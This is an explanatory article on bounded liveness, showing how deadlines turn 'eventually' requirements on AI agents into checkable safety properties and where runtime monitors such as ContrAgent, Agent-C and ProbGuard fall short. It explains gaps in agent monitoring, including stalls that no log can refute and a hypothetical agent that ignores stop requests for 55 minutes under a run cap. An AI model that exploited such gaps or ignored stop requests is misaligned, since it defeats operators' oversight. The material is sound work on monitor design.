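# Bounded liveness: deadlines in place of "eventually" in requirements on AI agents

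## What does "eventually" ask of an agent, and why can no record of a run refute it?

Bounded liveness is a way of writing requirements for computer systems. It takes a requirement that something must eventually happen, which computer scientists call a liveness property, and replaces "eventually" with a deadline. For example, "the server eventually answers" becomes "the server answers within two seconds". The technique comes from work on ordinary software and is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a payment system or an email account, reads the result and chooses again.

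Many requirements on agents have the form "something eventually happens". A shop that lets an agent handle complaints may require that a confirmation follows every refund, and an operator may require that the agent stops after a stop request. Neither requirement sets a deadline, so no partial log can prove that the agent broke it.

### Traces, "always" and "eventually"

A trace is the sequence of states or events that a run of the agent produces. The refund agent's trace might begin with a customer writing in, the agent looking up the order, a supervisor approving the refund, and the agent issuing it. Every possible trace either satisfies a requirement or breaks it. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite, and if a run ends, they extend its trace by repeating the last state forever. At any moment, an observer has only the part of the trace seen so far, which is called a finite prefix.

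Temporal logic adds to ordinary logic a handful of operators for talking about positions in a trace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, describes it as the dominant specification language in that field. Two of its operators are enough for present purposes. "Always p" holds at a position if p is true there and at every later position. "Eventually q" holds at a position if q is true there or at some later one. Some authors write them as a box and a diamond, others as G (globally) and F (finally). With the box and diamond, the two requirements are:

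$$\Box(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{confirmation})$$

$$\Box(\text{stop request} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stopped})$$

The top line means that wherever the agent issues a refund, a confirmation appears there or later. The general form, always (trigger implies eventually response), is an unbounded response. In TLA+, a specification language for software, this form has its own symbol and is called "leads to". *TLA-Verus* (2026), a paper on using language-model agents to prove such properties of code, also uses that name.

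The formula sets no time limit, so a confirmation that arrives nine years after the refund satisfies it. A single confirmation after three refunds also satisfies it, because the formula doesn't match confirmations to refunds. A shop that wants a message for each refund can easily fix this by writing the formula separately for each order number. The missing time limit is harder to fix.

### Safety and liveness

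Leslie Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to the study of programs in 1977. Informally, safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things do. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave liveness its standard definition, in terms of finite prefixes, in 1985. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) rebuilds both notions from finite prefixes, with machine-checked proofs.

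A bad prefix is a finite prefix of a trace after which the requirement is violated no matter what happens next. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. "The agent never issues a refund without approval" is a safety property. Suppose the agent issues a refund at step 5 with no approval in steps 1 to 4. Even if the supervisor approves at step 6 and the customer sends the money back at step 7, the refund went out unapproved, and an auditor can point to step 5 as the violation.

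A liveness property has no bad prefixes, meaning that whatever the agent has done so far, some continuation satisfies the requirement. Suppose someone claims that a log refutes "the agent eventually stops". The log has n entries, and none of them is a stop. If the agent stops at entry n + 1, the longer log satisfies the requirement, so the original log had not ruled out success. If the agent does something else at that step, the same argument applies to the log of n + 1 entries, because it holds for a log of any length, whatever the entries contain.

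Repeated log entries don't prove that an agent is stuck in an endless loop, even if it has made the same status check four hundred times since the stop request and got the same result each time. Inferring an endless loop from repetition works in model checking, where a program examines every possible run of a mathematical model. If a model with finitely many states returns to a state it has already visited, it can repeat the same cycle forever, and that endless run is a counterexample. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, explains why this reasoning does not carry over to logs. A log usually contains the values of a few variables, not the complete state of the system, so two identical entries may come from different states. For example, the agent's software might contain a retry counter, absent from the log, that is one short of its limit.

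Evidence that an agent is unlikely to stop does not refute "eventually" either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists as a limitation of standard temporal logics that a system either satisfies a property or does not, whereas a language-model agent behaves partly at random and its safety is a matter of probability. An operator who has waited an hour for the agent to stop has good evidence that it is stuck, but that evidence depends on knowing how long stopping normally takes, and the requirement does not include that figure.

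### What a monitor can report

A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports on a requirement. Bauer and colleagues argue that it needs three verdicts. It reports "true" if every possible continuation of the trace so far satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. No later event can change a verdict of "true" or "false", so the monitor can stop reading once it reaches one.

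Here are the verdicts on a short run of the refund agent, for three different requirements.

| Step | Event | The agent never issues a refund without its own approval | The agent eventually sends a confirmation | A confirmation follows every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund | pending | pending | pending |
| 2 | A supervisor approves it | pending | pending | pending |
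| 3 | The agent issues the refund | pending | pending | pending |
| 4 | The agent sends a confirmation | pending | satisfied | pending |
| 5 | The agent issues another refund, with no new approval | violated | satisfied | pending |
| 6 to 1,000 | The agent re-reads the order page | violated | satisfied | pending |

An agent can break the approval rule at any moment, so no finite record can confirm the rule, because an unapproved refund may always come later. By contrast, a single confirmation permanently satisfies "the agent eventually sends a confirmation", and no finite record can refute that requirement, because the agent may still send the confirmation later.

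The unbounded response in the last column gets no verdict at any step. It stays pending at step 4, when every refund so far has its confirmation, because another refund may follow and go unanswered. It stays pending at step 1,000 because the missing confirmation may still come. Amjad and colleagues prove this for requests and acknowledgements in general by giving two possible futures for an arbitrary prefix. If an acknowledgement occurs at every step from then on, every outstanding request is answered and the requirement holds. If requests keep coming forever and no acknowledgement ever does, the requirement fails. Both futures are possible after every prefix, so no prefix settles whether the requirement holds. They conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property".

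The stop requirement is slightly different, because the verdict depends on whether a stop is final. If it is, a monitor with that fact built in can report "satisfied" once the agent has stopped, since the agent will already be at rest when any later request arrives. If somebody can restart the agent, a later request may go unanswered, so the verdict remains pending. A log can't refute the requirement in either case.

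Requirements that defeat a monitor in this way are common. Bauer and colleagues found 97 usable formulas, in the logic they were studying, in a public collection of specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had compiled for a survey. They built the smallest possible monitor for each. For 43 of the formulas (44 in a later passage of the same paper), the monitor had only one state and output "inconclusive" whatever the input. These formulas came from the design of real systems, but watching those systems run could never show whether they complied.

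### When the run is over

One can object that an agent's run does end. If the refund agent closes a ticket with a refund but no confirmation, the log looks like a clear breach. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether tool-using agents follow procedures, likewise evaluates its formulas over finite traces, so "eventually confirmation" is false if no remaining position in the trace contains a confirmation.

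That reading is right for a complete trace, but poor for a log from an agent that is still working, or a log that breaks off because the recording stopped. Amjad and colleagues reject it for monitoring because an observer has seen only a prefix of some longer behaviour. A closed ticket does not always settle the matter either, since another process may send the email overnight. And if a cap on run length cut the agent off, the verdict partly reflects where somebody set the cap.

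Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart have also proposed a compromise: the monitor splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to whether the requirement would be met if the run ended at that point. Amjad and colleagues show a problem with this, using the example of a light that flashes on and off for ever. The light meets the requirement that it keep coming back on, yet the provisional verdict is false whenever the last observation finds it off. The refund requirement has the same weakness, since an auditor who cuts the log between the refund and its confirmation finds a presumed breach that a slightly longer log would have removed.

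### The same form in current specifications for agents

People are writing requirements of this kind for agents now. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, consider systems in which a host agent takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and hands these to other agents and to tools. They set out 30 properties in temporal logic, and label twelve of them as liveness. Among the twelve, in plain words:

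- every user prompt eventually gets a response from the host agent;
- every sub-task that the host agent hands out eventually produces a result;
- every sub-task, once created, eventually ends as completed, failed or cancelled.

Their notation adds only a marker for "on every possible run" to the operators above, and keeps the familiar form of a trigger and then eventually a response.

None of the twelve properties includes a time bound, and neither do two more, listed under fairness, which require that calls to other agents and to tool servers eventually receive a response. The paper does mention timeouts, both as events that can move a sub-task from one state to another and, in its definition of fairness, as one way a call to an outside agent may end. But no property fixes when a timeout must occur, so a system satisfies the list equally well whether its timeouts fire after a second or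 after a century.

This is defensible for Allegrini and colleagues' purpose, which is to verify models of agent systems. A model checker can find an endless run in which the response never comes, which no reader of logs can do. They leave the extraction of such models from real code to future work. Even once a model exists, it can fall out of step with the code, a problem the *TLA-Verus* paper describes as drift between specification and implementation. The two are separate documents in different languages, and nothing obliges anyone to revise the model when the code changes. Whoever is responsible for the deployed agent still has to examine what it does, using finite records.

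A sub-task may be waiting for a result from another agent that has crashed without anyone noticing. One of the twelve properties covers this case by requiring that a sub-task not remain indefinitely in the state of awaiting a dependency. After a minute the verdict on that property is pending, and after a month it is still pending, the same verdict a healthy sub-task gets two seconds into its wait. The paper's safety properties do not catch the stall either, because they rule out wrong moves and this sub-task makes none. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter essay on software specification, notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, which is why people write liveness properties. If the sub-task never moves again, it will have broken its liveness property, but nobody could show this at any point during the wait. To call the wait a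 breach, the operator needs a limit on its length, and the property does not contain one.

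## How does a deadline turn the requirement into a safety property?

The simplest limit on a wait is a number of steps in the trace. "Confirmation within k steps" holds at a position if a confirmation occurs there, or at the next position, or at any later one up to the k-th. Temporal logic has an operator X for "at the next position", and repeating it gives the definition:

$$\Diamond_{\le k}\,q \;\equiv\; q \lor Xq \lor XXq \lor \dots \lor X^k q$$

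Here X with a superscript k stands for k copies of X in a row. Putting this in place of plain "eventually" turns the unbounded response into a bounded response:

$$\Box(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{confirmation})$$

The number k is the deadline. A confirmation can come at the same position as the refund, so the window for each refund covers k + 1 positions. The deadline can also be measured in units of time instead of steps. *Bounded Response*, a template for writing such requirements, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of starting to assume a malfunction.

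### Why every breach now shows

Any trace that breaks the bounded requirement has a position i with a refund and no confirmation at any of the positions i to i + k. The prefix ending at i + k is a bad prefix, because anything that happens later is outside the window and cannot supply the missing confirmation. For any fixed k, every trace that breaks the requirement therefore has a bad prefix, so bounded response is a safety property.

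The argument fails for the unbounded requirement because its window has no last position at which to cut. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) says that "eventually" is not very useful in practice. People care about getting a result within two seconds, it says, and that is a safety property, violated once two seconds pass without a result.

A missed deadline appears in the log as k + 1 consecutive positions without a confirmation, rather than as a single event like an unapproved refund. Because that stretch is finite, a finite log is enough to establish the violation.

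A limit on the average wait does not have this advantage. A shop might promise, for example, that confirmations take at most two minutes on average. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) compares this kind of claim with a deadline by counting clock ticks between each request and the grant that answers it. The claim that the longest wait is at most v is permanently false as soon as one count exceeds v. No finite record can refute a claim about the average over an endless run, because enough quick answers later can always bring the average back down.

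### A checker with one counter

A program can check the bounded requirement with a single counter, which holds the age, in steps, of the oldest refund still waiting for a confirmation. At each new position the program applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If the position contains a confirmation, switch the counter off.
- If the counter is running, add one. If it reaches k, report a violation and stop.
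- If the position contains a refund, start the counter at zero. (With k = 0, this is already a violation.)

The program is always in one of k + 2 states: the counter is off, the counter shows a number from 0 to k − 1, or the program has reported a violation. No checker with fewer states would work, because each state needs a different number of further steps without a confirmation to reach a violation. Even so, a limit of 1,000 steps gives only 1,002 states, which fit in ten bits of memory.

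The following example applies the checker, with k = 3, to a run with refunds at positions 2, 4 and 7 and a confirmation only at position 5.

| Position | Event | Counter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer writes in | off | pending |
| 2 | Refund | 0 | pending |
| 3 | The agent reads the order page | 1 | pending |
| 4 | Refund | 2 | pending |
| 5 | Confirmation | off | pending |
| 6 | The agent reads the order page | off | pending |
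| 7 | Refund | 0 | pending |
| 8 | The agent reads the order page | 1 | pending |
| 9 | The agent reads the order page | 2 | pending |
| 10 | The agent reads the order page | 3 | violated |

The confirmation at position 5 comes at the last position allowed for the refund at 2. It also settles the refund at 4, whose window runs until 7. The refund at 7 has a window from 7 to 10. At position 9 a confirmation could still come in time, but none has come by position 10, so the breach is then certain. A confirmation at 11 would not undo it.

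One counter is enough because the oldest open refund always has the earliest deadline. A confirmation that arrives in time for that refund also comes after every younger open refund, so it settles them too. If none arrives in time, the requirement has already failed, whatever happens to the younger refunds.

This shortcut works only if one confirmation settles every open refund. If each order needs its own message, the checker needs a timer for each open order. Suppose the confirmation at position 5 names only the order refunded at position 2. The refund at 4 stays open, its window closes at 7, and the breach is certain three positions earlier than in the table. If the agent issues at most one refund per step, no more than k timers run at once, because after k steps every refund has been either confirmed or recorded as a violation. Without a deadline, the list of unconfirmed orders could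 grow with the length of the run.

### The same requirement, looking backward

The checker never needs to look ahead, and the requirement can be written to match. At no position may it be true that a refund occurred k steps ago and no confirmation has occurred since, counting the refund's own position. Some temporal logics have operators for the past as well as the future. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025), for instance, uses Y, "yesterday", for the previous position. With it the requirement becomes:

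$$\Box\,\neg\big(Y^k\,\text{refund} \;\land\; \neg\text{confirmation} \;\land\; Y\,\neg\text{confirmation} \;\land\; \dots \;\land\; Y^k\,\neg\text{confirmation}\big)$$

This is equivalent to the forward-looking form. If j = i + k, a refund at position i with no confirmation up to i + k is the same as a refund k steps before position j with no confirmation up to j. During the first k positions of a run, no position is k steps back, so the requirement cannot be violated yet.

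The backward form matters for rule languages that can only refer to the past. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes one, the policy language of the FORGE framework, in which a rule can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. Such a rule can't require the agent to send a confirmation eventually. But "no unconfirmed refund is k steps old" is a condition on the past, so a rule language that can count back through the history could check it before each action.

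### What the deadline changes in the meaning

Every trace that satisfies the bounded requirement also satisfies the original one, since a confirmation within k steps is a confirmation. The reverse does not hold. A confirmation that arrives k + 1 steps after its refund satisfies "eventually" and breaks the deadline. The bounded requirement is therefore strictly stronger. A larger k makes it weaker, but for every k there are traces with a wait one step longer, so no fixed deadline has the same meaning as "eventually". (Even a requirement that only says some bound exists is stronger than "eventually".)

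When the checker reports a breach at position 10, the agent really has breached the bounded requirement. But if the confirmation goes out at position 11, the agent has met the shop's original requirement, and the report is a false alarm. A better checker can't remove false alarms of this kind, because they come from the difference between the two requirements. The only way to make them rarer is to change the deadline or the agent.

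At position 10, no one can tell from the trace alone whether the confirmation is late or the run is a hang, in which the confirmation will never come, because a finite prefix without a confirmation can't show whether one will eventually arrive.

A deadline can wrongly flag a run that is only slow, but it catches every hang as long as the trace keeps growing past the deadline. A hang never produces a confirmation, so it violates any deadline, however long. A shop that sets its deadline too long detects the hang later.

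### The clock has to keep moving

With step counts, that last condition is easy to overlook because theorists treat traces as infinite, so position i + k always arrives. When the deadline is in seconds, the assumption has to be explicit. Other researchers had repeatedly observed that the standard division into safety and liveness doesn't fit real-time requirements, and that bounded response behaves much like safety although plain response is liveness. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explained this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. A requirement is a safety property relative to a condition if every trace that meets the condition and breaks the requirement has a prefix that no continuation meeting the condition can repair.

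His doctoral thesis, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), gives the full argument. Applied to refunds, it starts from a trace in which each entry carries a time, and a requirement that a confirmation arrive within 60 seconds of its refund. Whether this requirement is a safety property depends on what one assumes about the clock.

- **The clock never runs backward and eventually passes every value.** If no confirmation arrives in time, some later entry carries a time beyond the 60 seconds, and the prefix up to that entry is bad. The requirement is a safety property.
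- **The clock never runs backward but may stop.** Consider a trace in which the refund is waiting for its confirmation at time 0, still waiting at time 0, and so on forever. This trace breaks the requirement, yet each of its finite prefixes could continue with a confirmation at time 0. It has no bad prefix, so the requirement is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because a trace in which the refund is still waiting at second 61 is beyond repair.
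- **The clock may do anything.** Even after an entry at second 61, a confirmation stamped with second 30 would satisfy the requirement. Every prefix has a good continuation, and the requirement is a liveness property.

The same formula thus falls into three different classes. With a deadline, the problem still contains a liveness property, but it now belongs to the clock, which must eventually pass every value, rather than to the agent. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* likewise classes the ticking of a real-time clock as a liveness specification. This change helps anyone running an agent, since an ordinary clock is far more dependable than a language model choosing its next action. Henzinger adds that people who verify systems can write the requirement in the liveness style, which is often more intuitive, and prove it with the methods for safety, which are often simpler.

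### Zeno runs

A clock can also keep advancing without ever reaching a 60-second deadline. It might read 30 seconds, then 45, then 52.5, each time covering half of the remaining time. Computer scientists call such runs Zeno runs, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion. Physical clocks don't behave this way, but clocks in the mathematical models used for verification can.

Abadi and Lamport (1992), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, show how a specification can accidentally produce runs in which time never passes the deadline. They represent time as an ordinary variable, *now*, and impose a deadline through a rule that *now* may not pass the deadline until the required action has happened. Read as a program, this would meet deadlines by stopping time, which they admit looks absurd. They reply that the formula describes only that the action happens before *now* reaches a certain value, and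 does not prescribe how anyone brings this about.

A deadline causes a problem when the action can't happen in time. Abadi and Lamport's example is a message queue with a minimum and a maximum delay before each output. If the maximum is below the minimum, the model gets stuck as soon as a message reaches the head of the queue. It can't send the message until the minimum delay has passed, and the clock can't move past the maximum until the message is sent.

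A shop could make the same mistake in its refund rules. Suppose it forbids confirming a refund in the first 90 seconds, to leave time for reversing an error, but also requires confirmation within 60 seconds. In a model that enforces both rules, time never gets past second 60, so a verification program that searches for a refund still unconfirmed after 60 seconds finds none and reports that the agent always meets the deadline. Gómez (2006) warns in *Verification of Real-Time Systems* that Zeno runs and states in which time is stuck may invalidate the results of real-time verification tools, for both safety and liveness properties.

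Adding a rule that time must advance without limit does not repair the model, because it removes every run that gets stuck and leaves only runs without refunds. The deadline on confirmations is not meant to forbid refunds. Abadi and Lamport instead ask that a specification be "nonZeno", meaning that every finite behaviour it allows can be continued so that time grows without limit. They prove that specifications with a timer on each action have this property under certain conditions, including that no action's minimum delay exceeds its maximum. In a deployed agent, the contradictory rules would instead cause a missed deadline on every refund.

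Abadi and Lamport also distinguish two readings of "within 60 seconds" that differ when the required action is sometimes impossible, for example because the email service keeps going down. A volatile timer, in their terms, restarts whenever the action becomes impossible, so the confirmation is due only after 60 uninterrupted seconds of service. A persistent timer pauses instead, so the confirmation is due after 60 seconds of service in total. If the service drops out every 50 seconds, a volatile timer never runs out, and an agent that never sends the confirmation doesn't break the rule. A plain deadline that starts at the refund and runs through the outages is stricter than both, but it makes the agent responsible for the email service's failures.

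### Counting in the agent's own steps

Requirements on agents usually count steps, and the steps are usually the agent's own. ContrAgent, a framework by Xiao and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls against rules in temporal logic. Each action the agent takes adds one position to the trace. When a tool returns a result, ContrAgent adds it to the record of the call that produced it and creates no new position, so "next" means the agent's next action. This suits many rules, such as one requiring a particular tool call immediately after a trigger. ContrAgent enforces that rule by rejecting any other action the agent proposes in the meantime.

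A deadline counted this way, however, fails when the agent gets stuck, which is the case the shop wanted it for. Suppose the agent issues a refund as its 12th action and must confirm it within three actions. Its 13th action is a call to the email service, which never responds. A week later the trace still has 13 positions. Position 15, where the window would close, never comes, so a monitor that follows the rule exactly keeps reporting "pending". This is an everyday example of Henzinger's stopped clock.

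The ticks must therefore come from something that keeps running when the agent doesn't. One way is to make the clock part of the trace. In the example in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, a tick is an event of its own, alongside the request and the grant. If a separate process writes a tick to the log every second, the counter checker works as before, except that it adds one only at ticks. The measured wait may be off by up to one tick. If the same program runs the agent, writes the ticks and checks the rules one after another, a tool call that blocks the agent also blocks the clock.

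Step counts are still useful for the stop requirement, because an operator may care how much the agent does after the request as well as how long it takes to stop. "Stopped within 30 seconds" lets a fast agent send dozens of emails before the limit. "Stopped within two actions" prevents that, but an agent that started a forty-minute script just before the request may take no further action, so its count stays at zero while the script keeps deleting files. The operator can require both limits. The combination is still a safety property, because any violation breaks at least one limit and so has a bad prefix.

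### The end of a run as a hidden deadline

Frameworks that evaluate formulas over finite traces, such as AgentLTL and ContrAgent, implicitly use the end of the run as the deadline for "eventually". *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) restates the standard definition, in which a trace is a sequence of n states numbered 0 to n − 1, and "eventually q" holds at position i if q is true somewhere from i to n − 1. This is the bounded response "q within n − 1 − i steps".

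*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) makes the limit explicit by translating finite-trace formulas into formulas about infinite traces. The translation adds an "end of time" marker that starts to hold for everything at once and then holds permanently. For the translation to work, "eventually a confirmation" has to mean "a confirmation before the end of time".

Nobody chose the length of this deadline, and it differs from one refund to the next. In a run of 50 steps, a refund at step 3 has 47 steps left for its confirmation, while a refund at step 49 has one. Requirements with nested operators change more drastically. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats a warning by De Giacomo and Vardi, who introduced the finite-trace logic, that directly nested temporal operators give uninteresting formulas on finite traces. For example, "always eventually a status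 report" means on an infinite trace that the reports never cease. On a finite trace, the requirement must hold at the last position, where only a report at that position can satisfy it. That report also satisfies it at every earlier position, so the requirement means only that the last event is a status report.

The hidden deadline also means that a failure is recorded late. After a refund with no confirmation yet, ContrAgent treats the contract as still active and blocks nothing. When the session is about to end, the framework sends the agent a message for each open obligation, asking it to act, and records a failure for any that stays open. Xiao and colleagues prove that a safety property doesn't need this final check, because if the rule's assumptions about its surroundings held, a finished run fails if and only if the monitor had already found a failure at some prefix. They do need the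 check for the unbounded response.

A deadline alone does not always make the requirement a safety property, because a run may end before the deadline passes. Suppose the agent issues a refund at step 48, must confirm it within three steps, and the run ends at step 50. The ordinary next operator, X, is false when there is no next position, so with X the agent has violated the requirement even though it still had a step left. The bounded response is then not a safety property over finite traces, because the finished run violates it but could have been extended to include a confirmation at step 51. Finite-trace logic also has a "weak next" operator, which is true when there is no next position. With weak next, a deadline that is still open when the run ends is not violated, and the requirement is a safety property again. But an agent could then avoid ever confirming a refund by ending its run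 right after issuing it. A clock that belongs to the order and keeps running after the agent's session closes avoids both problems.

### A cap on the run and a deadline on the goal

The finite-trace reading also requires the run to end. Operators usually ensure this with a run cap, a limit on turns, tokens or minutes after which the surrounding software ends the run, whether or not the agent has finished its task. ContrAgent's vocabulary for rules includes counts of tool calls and tokens consumed, so a rule can limit either. "The run uses at most N tokens" is a safety property that a monitor can check with a running total. But it limits only resource use, so an agent can satisfy it without ever sending a confirmation.

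A cap guarantees that every finite-trace "eventually" requirement gets a verdict, but it does not make the awaited event happen. Reaching the cap does not indicate a breach either, since the agent may have confirmed every refund by then. A cap on turns has the same weakness as a deadline counted in the agent's own steps, because an agent frozen inside a tool call uses no turns and never reaches the limit. A cap in minutes works only if something outside the agent enforces it.

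The two kinds of limit are easiest to confuse in the stop requirement. Suppose every run has a hard cap of 60 minutes. If being cut off counts as stopping, every run satisfies "after a stop request the agent stops", even when the agent ignores all stop requests. An agent asked to stop at minute 5 may keep working for another 55 minutes without violating the requirement. If the requirement instead sets a deadline of 30 seconds after the request, that agent violates it at 5 minutes 30 seconds.

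## What can a monitor do once there is a deadline?

Even with a deadline, no monitor can report that the agent has permanently satisfied the refund requirement, because another refund may always follow. But a monitor that keeps a separate entry for each refund can give a final answer for each one within k steps, changing "pending" to "satisfied" if a confirmation arrives in time or to "violated" if the deadline passes without one.

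A monitor needs only the deadline and a clock to detect a breach. Preventing one is harder, because if the agent has not sent a confirmation, the monitor must get one sent.

### The countdown inside a monitor

In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' framework for checking agents' tool calls, the rules are contracts. Each contract has an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must supply and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For instance, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee may be that the agent refunds only within the authorized limit.

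On paper, ContrAgent compiles each assumption and guarantee into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events arrive. The software takes a cheaper route. It stores whatever part of the formula the agent still has to satisfy, and rewrites that remainder after each event. Applied to the refund at position 7 in the earlier example, which had a deadline of three steps, the rewriting gives:

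| Position | Event | Still owed without a deadline | Still owed with a deadline of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Refund | a confirmation at some later position | a confirmation in the next 3 positions |
| 8 | The agent reads the order page | a confirmation at some later position | a confirmation in the next 2 positions |
| 9 | The agent reads the order page | a confirmation at some later position | a confirmation at the next position |
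| 10 | The agent reads the order page | a confirmation at some later position | impossible: violated |

If a requirement has a deadline, each idle step leaves the agent less time, until the requirement can no longer be met. Idle steps don't change what remains of a requirement that has no deadline.

This method never reports a violation that has not happened, but it can report one late. It recognises a violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", and the formula can become impossible to satisfy before then. Suppose a guarantee requires a confirmation message within three steps of a refund and forbids all messages after the customer's account closes. If the account closes one step after the refund, before the agent has sent the confirmation, the agent can no longer comply. The software may still show the case as open until the countdown ends.

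ContrAgent gives each contract one of three values: "idle" if the assumption has failed, "fail" if the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and "active" otherwise. A contract is "active" both when nothing is outstanding and when a refund is waiting for its confirmation, so an operator who wants to see open refunds needs more information than this value provides.

A deadline lets a monitor treat a missing confirmation as a failure before ContrAgent's end-of-session check. As long as a session that ends early does not itself count as a breach, Xiao and colleagues' result on safety properties applies. An auditor who replays the log later then reaches the same verdict as the live monitor, provided the assumption held. The result concerns exact verdicts, so it does not cover the lateness of the rewriting method.

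The framework also has a test for the time elapsed since an event, which uses the timestamps in the log. Xiao and colleagues leave it out of their formal model. This test doesn't help when an agent freezes either, because ContrAgent evaluates its tests only when an event arrives.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured how often the agent completed tasks the procedures allow and how often it was kept from completing tasks the procedures forbid.

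| Condition | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

These figures do not measure the effect of deadlines separately, because the procedures consist of checks that must come before an action and limits on amounts, which are the rules that blocking handles best. The healthcare result is still relevant to deadlines. Completion fell from 90% to 83% in those tasks, and the authors attribute the drop to an agent that did not try again after a block, although it had received a message explaining the block and was free to retry.

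### What other monitors for agents can express

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it. Developers write rules such as "find the customer's user ID before opening an order". A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, tests whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the proposed call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate again until it produces a compliant call or reaches a retry limit. On the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with tool-use policies from 77.4% to 100%.

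Kamath and colleagues define an agent as compliant if its trace satisfies the rules at every step. That suits rules about order, but a requirement that gives the agent time needs careful wording. For example, a rule that every refund in the trace has a confirmation is false right after a refund, so a literal check would reject every refund. The rule has to stay true while time remains, as the backward-looking form "no unconfirmed refund is k steps old" does.

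*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) starts from bounded response. One of its traffic rules requires a self-driving car to move within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, once the light is green and the road is clear. The monitor starts a countdown when the trigger occurs and, if the countdown runs out, enters a violation state that it never leaves. The rule therefore becomes "never reach the violation state". This is the counter checker again, except that the definition as printed gives the car one cycle too many. The countdown starts at K, the deadline in cycles, and reaches zero K cycles after the trigger, but the monitor records a violation only on the next cycle without a response. The extra cycle adds a tenth of a second to the ten-second rule and lengthens another rule's two-cycle limit for stopping at a red light by half.

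ProbGuard goes beyond detecting breaches and estimates how likely one is. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. It combines the chain with the countdown to compute the probability that the current run will never reach the violation state, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned 15.84 seconds before the car broke a rule about stopping for a yellow light. That rule has a ten-second deadline, so the warning must have come before the countdown began. In effect, the model predicted both that the obligation would arise and that the car would fail to meet it in time.

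Early warnings have a price. Wang and Wei ran the monitor on safe drives, in which no breach occurred:

- with intervention below a 30% chance of staying safe, it raised no needless warnings;
- with intervention below 50%, it flagged 75% of the safe drives;
- with intervention below 70%, it flagged all of them.

Each chain was learned from only 30 runs, well below the number the paper's analysis requires for a formal guarantee. The car went on to meet its deadlines, so these needless warnings are not false alarms in the sense used so far.

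A monitor can also check a deadline by looking back over a time window. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) supervise agents that plan medical evacuations in simulated military missions. Their policy requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within the hour. Under the corresponding rule, when an aircraft launches for an urgent casualty, the casualty event must have occurred within the past hour.

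This rule works badly as a deadline because its window looks backward from the response. If the agent never requests a launch, the monitor finds no violation, because it has no launch to check. If the agent requests one after 61 minutes, the rule forbids it, and a casualty who has already waited too long waits longer.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that none of their rules requires something to happen in the future, and that their framework cannot currently express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". The backward-looking form could express this requirement with a deadline, but the monitor would have to check it as time passes, not only when the agent proposes an action.

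They also point out a problem with counting positions in a log. A single tool call can make several things true at once, and if the log records each of them as a separate position, the length of every window changes without any error message. For example, a refund call that updates the order, the balance and the ledger could use up a three-step deadline before the agent has done anything else.

Some monitoring languages restrict how a deadline can be specified. In metric first-order temporal logic, which Kekatos and colleagues use for their time rules, a time bound has to be a constant. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a system whose time limit depends on the data in each request. Because the limit varies, the system computes the deadline when the request goes out and writes it into the log entry, so the monitor only has to compare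 two recorded times. A shop could do the same to allow more time for large refunds. If no answer arrives, the log holds only the deadline, and the monitor has to compare it with the current time.

### Why blocking is not enough

In 2000, Fred Schneider worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce if it can only abort the program. His monitor checks each action before it happens and either accepts it or aborts the program, without any information about what the program will do next. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises his result, which is that the requirements such a monitor can enforce are exactly the safety properties.

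A monitor can't send an email by blocking actions. Yet bounded response is a safety property, so the result seems to imply that a monitor can enforce the refund deadline by blocking. The explanation depends on what advances the clock.

Suppose an agent must send the customer a confirmation within three of its own actions after a refund, and it has already taken two others. Its next action must be the confirmation, and a monitor can reject anything else. ContrAgent removes rejected actions from the trace, so the count stays at two until the agent proposes the confirmation. The agent therefore can't break the rule, but it can give up or propose the same forbidden action forever, and the customer hears nothing.

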